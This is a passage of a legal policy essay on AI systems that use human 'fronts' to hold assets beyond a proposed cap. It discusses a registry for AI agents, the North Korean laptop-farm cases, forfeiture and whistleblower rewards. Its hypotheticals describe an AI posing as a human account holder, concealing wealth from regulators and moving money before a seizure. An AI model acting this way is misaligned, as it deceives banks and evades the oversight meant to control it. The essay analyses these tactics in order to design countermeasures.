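Under the customer-identification rules that Arbel and colleagues cite, a bank must have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. It collects and checks the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. Brokers have similar duties. Banks and brokers must also file a suspicious-activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money is criminal or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, and they may not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023.

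The teacher would pass the identity check because he is who he claims to be. Banks must often ask who owns or controls a company that opens an account, but they mostly assume that an individual customer is acting for himself. Monitoring transactions is more likely to catch him. A retired teacher whose account receives business payments from strangers and trades all night looks odd, but someone who uses an AI agent to run a small business and invest the profits would look much the same. A broker that reported both would add many reports about innocent customers to the 4.6 million.

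### A registry for AI systems

Arbel and colleagues want similar checks for AI systems that act through algorithmic corporations, their proposed legal entities with human owners and AI managers. A national registry would list each corporation, its owner and the public keys that verify its digital signatures. An AI buying something would present a signed credential, and the seller's software would check it against the registry in well under a second. The registry could also record limits, such as a $10,000 cap on what a particular agent may commit its corporation to. A regulator could presumably use the same registry to add up an AI's declared assets, which would not be possible with separate files like those gun dealers keep.

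AI systems doing anything economically significant would have to register and show their credentials, and businesses dealing with them would have to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the AI caused. Unregistered systems would lose access to legitimate finance, and presenting a false credential would carry civil and criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

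They expect many businesses to demand credentials voluntarily, since a seller wants to know whom it can sue. But they give four reasons why this would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. An AI may lie about who it is. Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity themselves. And an honest business may prefer not to ask, because checks cost money and drive away customers. This last reason is stronger than it may seem, because under Global-Tech a business that never asks is usually not wilfully blind, so only a duty to ask would make its failure to ask an offence.

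The registry alone would not expose the teacher. Arbel and colleagues write that people transacting in their own capacity would face no new identification burdens, and the teacher would look like such a person to a broker. The AI breaks the rules when it logs in as him without a credential, but the broker sees only his password. The registry could make fronts more valuable, because an AI that banks turn away has more reason to use a human's name. The broker would still need to ask human customers whether an AI controls or benefits from the account.

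### The Americans who fronted for North Korean workers

The closest existing case involves Americans who helped North Korean computer programmers get remote jobs. Sanctions and hiring checks would normally exclude these programmers, whose government takes most of their wages. A North Korean programmer living in China, for example, applies to an American company under a stolen or borrowed American identity. The company mails a laptop to an American address. A facilitator there keeps it on and installs software that lets the programmer use it from abroad, so the work seems to come from the facilitator's home. The wages go into an American bank account, and the facilitator keeps a share or a fee and sends the rest overseas.

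Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona. IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes a scheme involving 309 American companies and 68 stolen identities. Chapman labelled each laptop with its company and identity, and sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. Agents seized more than 90 laptops in a search of her home in October 2023. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money.

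Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, supervised at least five other facilitators. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he and Zhenxing Wang set up companies with no employees or operations to make the North Korean programmers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), a security researcher says that a growing number of recruitment agencies unknowingly vouch for such workers.

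Three men in a Georgia case did something closer to what the teacher does, lending their own identities to workers they knew were abroad. The Justice Department announced in November 2025 that two of them, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, then a soldier, had also taken drug tests for the workers. Newsmax (2026) reports their sentences and that of the third man, Audricus Phagnasay.

| Facilitator | Payment received | Sentence | Forfeiture |
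|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | $176,850 | 102 months in prison | $284,556, plus a judgment for $176,850 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months in prison | $600,000 between them |
| Erick Prince | $89,000 | 18 months in prison | $89,000 |
| Matthew Knoot | $15,100 | 18 months in prison | $15,100, plus the same in restitution |
| Alexander Travis | At least $51,397 | 12 months in prison | $193,265 |
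| Jason Salazar | At least $4,500 | 3 years' probation | $409,876 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | At least $3,450 | 3 years' probation | $681,926 |

The fronts were poorly paid. Knoot's $15,100 was about 6 per cent of the wages that passed through his Nashville laptop farm. Chapman's fee was about 1 per cent of the $17 million, and Fortune (2025) confirms that the judgment against her was based on that fee. The teacher received a similarly small share, $48,000 over two years on assets of $3 million.

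The sentences vary widely. Chapman and Kejia Wang ran large operations and used stolen identities, and Chapman's charge of aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years. The three who lent their own names got a year in prison or probation. If courts treated a first-time front the same way, he would get far less than the maximum, even if the maximum were five or ten years.

The forfeiture orders in Georgia are more striking, since Phagnasay must forfeit almost 200 times what he is known to have earned. The three orders add up to about $1.29 million, close to the $1.28 million in wages that the whole scheme brought in, so the court seems to have ordered each man to forfeit the wages paid under his name. On the same basis, the teacher would owe $3 million even if the AI had already moved it. The government may not be able to collect such sums from people who earned a few thousand dollars.

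This was wire fraud, because the employers were paying someone other than the person they thought they were paying, so prosecutors did not need a special law on fronting. An American who let an AI system hold remote jobs in his name would probably commit the same crime today, with or without a cap. It is harder to call the teacher's broker a victim, since it executes the trades it expected and collects its usual commission.

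Some facilitators may not have understood what they were doing. Tom's Hardware's *Canadian Mounties raid home of unwitting occupant hosting North Korean laptop farm* describes a homeowner in British Columbia whom a stranger recruited on the freelance site Fiverr. The stranger offered 20 per cent of the workers' income for hosting laptops and, in the homeowner's words, "just sending crypto and some login stuff". Police searched the home in April 2026 and held the homeowner for a day, but had brought no charge when the article was published. An AI could make the same offer, and the recruit would know just as little about who was making it.

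### Whether the schemes have shrunk

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, which covers Knoot and Prince, reports that eight laptop farmers were sentenced in the five months to May 2026. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in one week in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The following month, prosecutors announced charges against 14 people over jobs at about 70 companies.

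The government has also offered money for information. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $15 million in total when Chapman was sentenced in July 2025. In April 2026 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information that would disrupt the scheme's finances, naming eight of the Wangs' alleged associates, all still at large, and one suspected programmer. The April offer was not aimed at neighbours who might notice a house full of laptops, so it is little evidence of whether rewards would expose ordinary fronts.

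None of this seems to have ended the schemes. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, quotes CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, as expecting raids on a laptop farm to have only a limited and mostly local effect. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that later in October the Treasury sanctioned two Russians, accusing each of laundering about $3.5 million in programmers' earnings since 2024 or 2025.

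Revenue estimates cannot settle the question. SecurityWeek gave a range of $250 million to $600 million a year in 2025, while Baker McKenzie cites a Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024. The difference may come from method rather than growth, and nearly all the sentences came after 2024. Holland & Knight (2026) still used $800 million a year in August 2026. The cases described here, including the October charges, are not the only ones, but they involve about $27 million over several years, or roughly 3 per cent of one year's revenue on the higher estimate.

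VOA's *북한 IT 노동자 위장취업 도운 미국인 기소* reports that prosecutors charged an Ohio man, Trey Nolte, on October 30, 2026. They had named him as an uncharged co-conspirator in an indictment announced earlier that month. They allege that he kept just over $20,000 of the $320,000 in wages he collected, and he faces up to 52 years in prison. The alleged conspiracy ran until January 2026, six months after Chapman's heavily publicised sentence. If the allegations are true, her sentence did not deter this group, though it may have deterred others, who would not appear in court records.

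Otto reports that, according to an FBI advisory, employers' improved detection of false identities has led North Korean workers to pay Americans to appear in interviews, take drug tests and access accounts, and to look for recruits under financial strain. Demand for people to front for AI systems would probably increase in the same way if banks became good at spotting them.

### How much criminal money the regime catches

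The usual estimates suggest that authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze well below 1 per cent of laundered criminal proceeds, and probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union froze about 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated about 1.1 per cent. Pol (2020) argued in *Anti-money laundering* that the policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

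These recovery rates depend on estimates of total criminal proceeds, which nobody can observe. If the true total were half the estimate, every rate would double. Pol's cost figure is also uncertain because it relies on surveys of what companies say they spend on compliance. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) doubted that the system could be evaluated without better data. Still, total proceeds would have to be far below the estimates for the recovery rates to be high.

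Defenders of the regime reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. Bank reports help police identify suspects and prove other crimes, and identity checks may discourage some criminals from using banks. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (2020), an estimated 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found in 2018 that a median of about 4 per cent of its respondents' suspicious-activity reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. Both findings can be true, since investigators may search the database of reports for a suspect they already have without contacting the bank. Such searches would help less with fronts, whom nobody yet suspects.

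A launderer's chance of getting caught may also differ from the 1 per cent recovery rate. Police might catch one mule in ten and recover nothing, because each account was emptied within hours. They could catch fewer people fronting for AI systems but find a great deal of money in each account, since the teacher's job is to keep the assets rather than pass them on. The chance of getting caught matters more than the recovery rate to a person deciding whether to take the $2,000 a month, and none of these studies measures that chance.

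## Taking the shielded assets

If investigators find a front's account while it still holds money, the government can use forfeiture, which means taking property because of its link to an offence. Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property, and the government can win it without convicting anyone.

### Criminal and civil forfeiture

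Section 982 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a judge who sentences someone for money laundering to order forfeiture of any property "involved in" the offence, or traceable to such property. Prosecutors must first prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Federal appeals courts generally accept a lower standard for the link between the property and the crime, because they treat forfeiture as part of the sentence.

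Civil forfeiture under section 981 covers the same laundered property and the proceeds of a long list of other crimes. The government only has to show that the property is more likely than not forfeitable. If it argues that the property was involved in a crime, it must also show a substantial connection between the two. An acquittal usually doesn't prevent forfeiture. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the government seek forfeiture of 89 firearms after a jury had acquitted their owner. Congress then changed the rule for guns, but not for most other property.

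The main forfeiture rule for straw purchasers is section 934, which applies only after a conviction under the 2022 offences. If the boyfriend paid his girlfriend $100 for buying the pistol, she would forfeit the $100. She might also lose the car she drove to the shop, because the section covers any of her property that she used in the crime. A separate section covers the pistol.

The gun law's wording would fit the teacher's case badly. The $3 million came from honest customers, so it may not be proceeds of his crime, and he would say it was never his own property. A fronting law should therefore copy the laundering statutes and cover property "involved in" the offence. The wording could also change the amount taken, because section 981 deducts direct costs from the proceeds when someone sells lawful services in an illegal manner. If an AI spent $2 million on computing power to earn $3 million,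 a law that covered only proceeds might take just $1 million.

### Why the state might sue the money

In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself, so the case has a name like *United States v. $3,000,000*. The method grew out of admiralty law, where a court could seize a ship while its owner was overseas. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the ship as the offender and let the case proceed without a conviction.

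This suits cases where the principal is an AI, which nobody can arrest or, under current law, convict. The government would have to prove that an AI was behind the teacher's account, but it would not have to identify the AI or show that the copy that gave the orders still exists.

The AI could not contest the case either. Section 983 of the U.S. Code lets "any person" claim seized property and defines an owner as a person, so only the front, or perhaps the company that runs the AI, could file a claim. This makes forfeiture easier for the state but conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's reasons for giving AI systems property. They want an AI to be confident that it will keep what it earns lawfully. If the state could take its assets on a bare probability without hearing from it, the AI would have less reason to hold them openly. A legislature that let AI systems own property should probably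 let them file claims too.

The government can ask a judge for a seizure warrant to secure the money before the AI can move it. Like a search warrant, this requires probable cause. If a warning would put the money at risk, a judge can also freeze it without notice for up to 14 days. Neither order helps much with cryptocurrency if only the AI has the keys.

The government's title dates from the offence, so the AI can't defeat it by moving the money to another front. But a seller who gave fair value and had no reason to be suspicious can keep the payment. An AI can therefore put money beyond forfeiture by spending it, for example on computing power.

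### Nominees and innocent owners

A nominee holds title to property that somebody else controls or enjoys. Courts look past the title and ask who paid for the property, who makes decisions about it and who benefits from it. Section 983's definition of an owner excludes "a nominee who exercises no dominion or control over the property".

This leaves the teacher with little to argue. If the AI does all the trading through his login, he has no control and so no claim. If he says he made the trades himself, he may count as an owner, but not an innocent one, because he knew about the arrangement. He must also make his claim under oath, which could give prosecutors another false statement to charge.

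The innocent-owner defence protects people whose property somebody else used in a crime. The owner has to show that she probably did not know about the crime, or that she did everything reasonable to stop it once she found out. Promptly reporting the crime to the police and withdrawing permission to use the property can be enough.

Suppose a man shares a bank account with his wife and discovers that she is using it to front for an AI. He can keep his own share of the money if he reports her, but may lose it if he says nothing. The defence therefore gives some relatives a reason to report even without a reward.

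A front who honestly believed he was working for Marcus, the investor in Singapore, has no claim to the AI's money, but he might keep his pay. He would have to show that he gave value for it and had no reasonable cause to suspect it was forfeitable. This is harder than avoiding a conviction, because a front who was careless but not wilfully blind could be innocent of the crime and still lose his pay.

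### Can a front owe money he never kept?

Terry Honeycutt managed sales at his brother's hardware store in Tennessee. Over three years the store sold more than 20,000 bottles of an iodine water purifier, many of them to people making methamphetamine. The profit was $269,751.98. His brother agreed to forfeit $200,000, and the government wanted the remaining $69,751.98 from Terry, who earned a salary and owned no part of the store.

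In 2017 the Supreme Court refused, without dissent, to make Terry forfeit the proceeds, because the drug statute covers only proceeds that a person "obtained" and he had obtained none. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Sotomayor imagines a farmer who makes $3 million selling marijuana on college campuses and pays a student $300 a month to deliver it. The student would have to forfeit the $3,600 he earned in a year, but not the farmer's $3 million.

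The teacher's $48,000 looks like the student's pay, but the student only delivered packages, while the $3 million is in the teacher's own account. Sotomayor quotes a dictionary that defines "obtain" as "to come into possession of", which seems to include the teacher. She also writes that the farmer obtains the money when buyers pay it to the student, but she does not address whether the student obtains it too. The Georgia court that ordered Audricus Phagnasay to forfeit far more than he had earned seems to have read "obtain" broadly, but he had pleaded guilty, so perhaps nobody argued the point.

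The ruling may not apply to a fronting law. Shearman & Sterling's *Supreme Court Of The United States Finds Criminal Forfeiture Statute Does Not* describes the holding as concerning section 853(a), the drug provision, and appeals courts have disagreed about extending it to other statutes. If a fronting law covered property "involved in" fronting, forfeiture would not depend on what the front obtained.

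If the money is gone, the court in a criminal case can take other property of equal value from the defendant, provided that his own act or omission put the original out of reach. Giving an AI the password might count as such an act. Section 982 protects a launderer from this if he merely handled the money and did not keep it, unless he made three or more transactions totalling at least $100,000 within twelve months. Most people who fronted for a rich AI would meet that threshold.

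### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. Customs inspectors found Hosep Bajakajian and his family about to board an international flight with $357,144 in cash. He could lawfully have taken it abroad if he had reported it, and the trial judge found that he meant to use it to repay a lawful debt. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that taking the whole sum would be grossly disproportional to his offence. The sentencing guidelines allowed at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and the only harm was that the government lacked some information.

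Lying to a broker about an AI is also a reporting offence. It most resembles Bajakajian's when the AI is below its cap and could have held the money openly. Above the cap, the government has a better argument, because the lie lets the AI keep wealth it may not legally hold and hides that wealth from fines. Legislators could strengthen the argument by making concealment for an AI a serious crime in itself. Congress did something similar in 2001, when it made bulk cash smuggling a separate offence from failing to report the cash.

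The same limit applies to state legislatures. Tyson Timbs sold undercover police $225 worth of heroin, and Indiana tried to take the $42,000 Land Rover he had used. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court deals blow against civil forfeiture* reports that he had bought it with insurance money after his father's death, and that the maximum fine for his offence was $10,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the ban on excessive fines binds the states. Steptoe's *Supreme Court extends protections against civil forfeitures to state proceedings* points out that the Court left in place an earlier rule applying the ban to civil forfeitures that are at least partly punitive. The state courts then held the forfeiture of the Land Rover unconstitutional.

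It is less clear how these cases apply when the money belongs to an AI. If the $3 million was never the teacher's, he has a weak argument that losing it is an excessive fine on him, and the AI has no recognised constitutional rights. He would have a much stronger argument against an order to pay $3 million from his own savings.

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that owners of seized cars have no constitutional right to a separate early hearing on whether the police may keep the cars while the forfeiture case is pending. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned whether much of modern civil forfeiture is constitutional. A fronting law that relied on civil forfeiture might therefore face a serious challenge later.

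### A worked example

Suppose a legislature makes fronting a crime and copies the forfeiture rules for money laundering. A pharmacist holds $12 million for an AI in a bank account, to which she has added $1 million of her own. The AI has paid her $150,000, which she keeps in a separate savings account.

| Money | Criminal forfeiture, if she is convicted | Civil forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's $12 million, still in the account | The state takes it | The state takes it |
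| The AI's $12 million, if the AI has moved it | She may owe up to $12 million from her other property | The state must trace it or take matching money left in the account |
| Her $150,000 in pay | The state takes it, or other property of equal value if she has spent it | The state takes it if it can trace it |
| Her own $1 million | She keeps it unless it helped to hide the AI's money or she owes a substitute for missing money | She keeps it unless it helped to hide the AI's money or replaces money that has left |

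The hardest question is whether the government can take the pharmacist's own $1 million. In laundering cases, courts have taken clean money that its owner mixed with dirty money to disguise the dirty money. The pharmacist could therefore lose her savings if she added them to make the account look normal. If she used one account only for convenience, a court could divide it and return her share. She knew about the AI, so she cannot use the innocent-owner defence, but the government still has to connect her savings to the crime.

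If the AI withdraws its $12 million the night before the seizure, her savings are still at risk. In a civil case, the state can take other money in the same bank account in place of what the AI withdrew, as long as it sues within a year of the offence. This rule covers cash and bank deposits but not shares.

### Who bears the loss

If the account is full when the state seizes it, the AI loses $12 million and the pharmacist loses $150,000. She loses more if the AI promised her a share at the end, or if she planned to keep the money because the AI could not sue her for it. Forfeiture therefore deters the AI more than the front, unless the front has a stake in the assets. Her savings in the account give her a stake, and so does the risk of having to replace missing money. But the state can't collect more than she has, so a front with no savings would mainly fear prison.

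Losing the $12 million to forfeiture also deters the AI less than it might seem. If the AI is already at its cap and would otherwise have had to turn the work away, forfeiture leaves it worse off by only the pharmacist's fee and the cost of doing the work. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, it keeps $9.6 million on average before those costs, compared with nothing if it obeys. To make the arrangement unprofitable on average, a court would usually have to fine the AI's openly held assets as well, as Salib and Goldstein's scheme would allow. Forfeiture is a stronger deterrent when the AI is below its cap, because it could have kept the same money honestly.

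### Using the money to pay informants

Forfeited money can pay for whistleblower rewards, which also put pressure on the front. The Justice Department's Assets Forfeiture Fund receives money from federal forfeitures and can pay people whose information leads to a forfeiture. In August 2024 the department began a pilot programme that offers whistleblowers a share of the forfeitures in some corporate crime cases.

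If a fronting law gave informants a tenth of what the state seized (a made-up figure), the reward for reporting the pharmacist's account would be $1.2 million, eight times what the AI paid her. Taxpayers would not have to fund it. But if the AI moved the money before the seizure, there might be nothing to share, so informants would have to trust the police to act quickly.

A bill from November 2026 would use rewards against insider trading on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The Block's *Rep. Casten seeks to curb prediction market insider trading* (2026) reports that Representatives Sean Casten and Ted Lieu want a Justice Department programme that takes anonymous reports of fraud in these markets. Informants could receive money if their information led to a successful enforcement action, and any forfeiture in the case would be an obvious source of that money.

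In one reported case, an American soldier allegedly used confidential information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. As with the teacher's account, the platform may notice nothing odd about such a bet, but a friend or colleague may know that it relied on inside information. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Its prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control Congress and Casten is competing to lead the House Financial Services Committee.

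### Policing for profit

Critics say forfeiture encourages agencies to pursue money rather than the worst crimes. Section 981 lets the federal government keep forfeited property or share it with local police who helped. Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011), in *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit in the United States*, found that local agencies received more from federal sharing where their state's law was less generous to them. This suggests the money influences what police do.

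The Justice Department's Inspector General (2017) examined 100 cash seizures by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in which agents appeared to have no warrant and found no drugs. The DEA could connect only 44 of them to an investigation, arrest or prosecution. The Inspector General picked these cases because they looked risky, so they are not representative of forfeiture as a whole.

Owners often have little reason to contest a forfeiture. *Policing for Profit* (Knepper and colleagues, 2020), from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Timbs, found a median cash forfeiture of $1,276 across 21 states and estimated that a lawyer costs at least $3,000 for even a simple case. In federal cases, owners may have as little as 35 days to file a claim after the government mails its notice letter. Owners can ask for their property back during the case if losing it causes hardship,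 but they can't ask for cash or bank funds unless the money belongs to a legitimate business.

Defenders reply that many people don't claim seized money because it came from crime and they would have to swear otherwise, and that the government uses some of the money to compensate victims. Since 2000, the government has also had the burden of proof in most federal civil cases and has had to pay the legal fees of owners who substantially win. These points are reasonable, but the lack of a claim doesn't show whether the owner was a drug courier or someone who could not afford a lawyer.

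In fronting cases, the danger is mostly to people like the woman who lets an AI agent invest her savings. An agency that kept what it seized would have a reason to treat her large, AI-run account as one held by a front. Even if she eventually won her case, she might go without her savings for a year or more.

Two bills in the U.S. Congress would have changed the federal forfeiture rules, but neither became law. One, in the 2015–16 Congress, would have made claims easier to file and excused some missed deadlines. The later Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act would have raised the standard of proof and sent forfeited money to the Treasury's general fund. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2023. Sending all the money to the Treasury would remove the agencies' financial motive to seize property, but rewards would then need separate funding. A fronting law could instead reserve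 a fixed part of each forfeiture for the informant and send the rest to the Treasury, leaving nothing for the agency that made the seizure.

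## How whistleblower reward programmes pay

Several American agencies already pay informants a share of the money their tips bring in. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays for tips about unpaid tax, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for tips about violations of securities law. In large cases, both agencies must pay anyone who meets the conditions. Under the Justice Department's newer programmes, officials decide whether to pay.

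### A tax tip

Suppose a builder hides several years of income in accounts under his sister's name, and his bookkeeper finds the bank statements. The bookkeeper describes the scheme on the IRS's Form 211 and explains how she learned of it. She can't stay anonymous, because she has to sign the form under penalty of perjury, but the IRS tries to keep informants' names confidential.

Section 7623 of the tax code guarantees a reward only if the tax, penalties and interest in dispute exceed $2 million. An individual taxpayer must also have had a gross income above $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. In smaller cases the IRS may choose to pay. The guaranteed reward is 15 to 30 per cent of what the IRS collects because of the tip. The maximum falls to 10 per cent if the information came mainly from public sources such as news reports, unless the informant was the original source.

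The bookkeeper then waits, often for about ten years. The IRS has to examine the builder's returns, win any dispute with him and collect the money, and it pays her only when he can no longer claim the money back. If the IRS collects $3 million, she receives between $450,000 and $900,000 of it.

She has 30 days to challenge the decision in the Tax Court. But a federal appeals court held in *Li v. Commissioner* (2022) that the Tax Court cannot review the IRS's refusal to act on a tip. If the builder fires her for reporting him, a 2019 law lets her seek her job back and twice her lost wages.

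The IRS whistleblower programme might already cover some people who front for an AI system, since a trading account in their name may hide taxable income that belongs to the AI's owner. But if the person fronting declares the gains and pays the tax, the IRS may have nothing to collect.

### A securities tip

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm discovers that his manager is inventing returns. He can report this to the SEC without giving his name if a lawyer submits the tip for him, though he must identify himself before the SEC pays. His information must be original, meaning it comes from his own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. An analysis of public documents can count if it reveals something people don't generally know.

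According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a case must lead to more than $1 million in monetary sanctions to qualify for awards, which must total between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. When the SEC wins a qualifying case, it posts a notice online, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply. SEC staff make a preliminary decision, which the whistleblower can contest, and the commissioners then make the final one. The whistleblower can appeal to a federal court against a refusal, but not against a percentage within the permitted range. The process usually takes several years.

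The SEC pays awards from a dedicated fund that Congress created and sanctions replenish, so the analyst's award doesn't reduce what defrauded investors get back. If his employer punishes him for reporting, he can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so telling only his boss would not qualify him for it.

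### Four programmes compared

The Treasury's FinCEN has a programme modelled on the SEC's. The Department of Justice (2024) set out the original terms of its corporate pilot, which pays informants out of forfeitures.

| | IRS | SEC | FinCEN | Justice Department corporate pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15–30% of what the IRS collects | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited and up to 5% of the next $400 million |
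| Minimum case | More than $2 million in dispute | More than $1 million in sanctions | More than $1 million in sanctions | More than $1 million forfeited, after costs |
| Information | Lower reward if mainly public | Original | Original | Original |
| Anonymous tip | No | Yes, through a lawyer | Yes, through a lawyer | Yes, through a lawyer |
| Retaliation by an employer | Labor Department complaint, then lawsuit | Lawsuit | Labor Department complaint, then lawsuit; a separate law for staff of insured banks | No right to sue under the programme, but prosecutors may hold it against the company |
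| Appeal | Tax Court | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | None |
| Source of funds | Money collected in the case | Dedicated fund | Dedicated fund | Forfeited assets |
| Usual delay | About ten years | Several years | No settled pattern yet | Until the forfeiture is final |

A Justice Department informant could receive at most $50 million, from a forfeiture of at least $500 million. If nothing counts against the informant, the department presumes that he should get the full 30 per cent of the first $10 million. It compensates individual victims before paying him, which can leave him little in a fraud case but would rarely matter in a fronting case.

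The FinCEN programme is a weak model for fronting because the statute excludes forfeitures from the sums that count towards a reward, and because the programme covers the wrong people. The Employment Law Group's *Whistleblowers Welcomed* describes the programme's subject as breaches of sanctions and of the Bank Secrecy Act, which sets banks' record-keeping and reporting duties. An informant might therefore earn a reward for reporting that the teacher's broker ignored obvious warning signs, but not for reporting the teacher.

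### FinCEN's proposed rules

FinCEN published proposed rules for its programme on April 1, 2026, and took comments until June 1. National Law Review's *Help Save the AML Whistleblower Program* (2026) sets out objections from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, and from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents whistleblowers and so has a financial interest in generous rules. They object that the proposal excludes corporate compliance officers and foreign officials, whom Congress did not exclude, and gives almost no guidance to informants outside the United States.

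Excluding compliance officers would matter a lot in fronting cases, since they are the people at a bank who review odd accounts. The argument for excluding them is that the bank already pays them to find suspicious customers, and a reward might tempt them to hold back a good case to claim the reward themselves. As a compromise, the Justice Department's pilot generally lets compliance officers qualify 120 days after they raise a matter inside the company. That wait would be too long for an account that an AI could empty in minutes.

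The critics also object that informants would have to file a government form before telling an employer or a journalist, which could deter honest people who tell their boss first. For fronting, though, the requirement has some merit, because every extra person who hears about the account could alert the AI before the government freezes the money.

### What the programmes have paid

SEC awards vary greatly from year to year. They totalled about $600 million in fiscal year 2023, $255 million in 2024, $60 million in 2025 and $158 million in 2026, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. A single $279 million award made up nearly half of the 2023 total. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reports that the SEC paid 48 people and turned down 275 claimants in 2025. The SEC then refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026,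 according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It made one award of more than $50 million the following April.

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal 2026 and paid 65 people, or about one for every 400 tips. That ratio isn't an informant's chance of payment, because the awards came from tips in earlier years and a few people submit thousands of tips each. Still, a potential informant would be unwise to count on an award.

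Future SEC awards may shrink, because awards are a share of sanctions and the agency is filing fewer enforcement actions. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that it filed 348 in fiscal 2026, down from 784 three years earlier, and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Awards follow sanctions by years, so any drop would come later. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, also paid informants more in its latest year than in the year before (Jarvis, 2026).

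In fiscal year 2024, the IRS paid whistleblowers about $123 million, or about 26 per cent of the roughly $475 million it collected using their information. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, has brought in far more. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) attributes about 70 per cent of the Justice Department's civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion, to whistleblowers. The False Claims Act wouldn't normally cover fronting, because the teacher takes no money from the government.

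The corporate pilot had received more than 1,000 submissions by December 12, 2025, according to PolicyRisk (2026). But in October 2026, more than two years after the pilot launched, the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page still listed the award claim forms as "available soon".

### Cash when prosecutors file charges

The Justice Department's Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), announced on October 20, 2026, avoids most of this delay. The announcement, in Eurasia Review's *Justice Department Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program To Combat Fraud*, describes WHIP as the first programme to pay an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. An informant can receive $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip about health-care fraud or fraud against certain federal agencies' programmes, and can still seek a larger award later.

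National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* explains that the department pays after it has filed and unsealed charges, with no minimum loss required. The pilot will initially run for three years. The Treasury has committed $25 million, so the department doesn't have to collect any forfeitures before it pays. If all of that money went to rewards, it would cover between 833 and 2,500 tips.

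*Cash At Indictment* (2026), by Benesch, a law firm that advises companies on such investigations, points out that an informant keeps the money even if a jury acquits the defendant. It also predicts that defence lawyers will tell juries the government has already paid its witness. The first $10,000 payment went to a YouTube influencer for a video about childcare fraud in Minnesota, but the daycare owner in the video had already pleaded guilty, so the payment is little evidence of how the programme will work.

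Benesch's first objection would be weaker if the government paid informants when it seized the money. By then a judge would have found probable cause, as a grand jury does before an indictment, and the state would also hold the assets. Informants would wait only weeks to learn whether their tips had worked.

### Informants who took part

The programmes differ most in how they treat people who helped to break the law. The IRS may reduce an award if the informant "planned and initiated" the scheme. Treasury regulations set the reduction at 67 to 100 per cent for the main planner, 34 to 66 per cent for a significant one and up to 33 per cent for a moderate one. An informant convicted for that planning role gets nothing.

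The SEC can reduce an award if the informant was culpable, and it cannot pay anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case. When it calculates an award, it also leaves out sanctions for conduct that the informant directed, planned or initiated. The Justice Department's antitrust programme pays 15 to 30 per cent of criminal fines of at least $1 million. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations*, the programme excludes leaders, originators and anyone who coerced others to take part, so more junior participants may still qualify.

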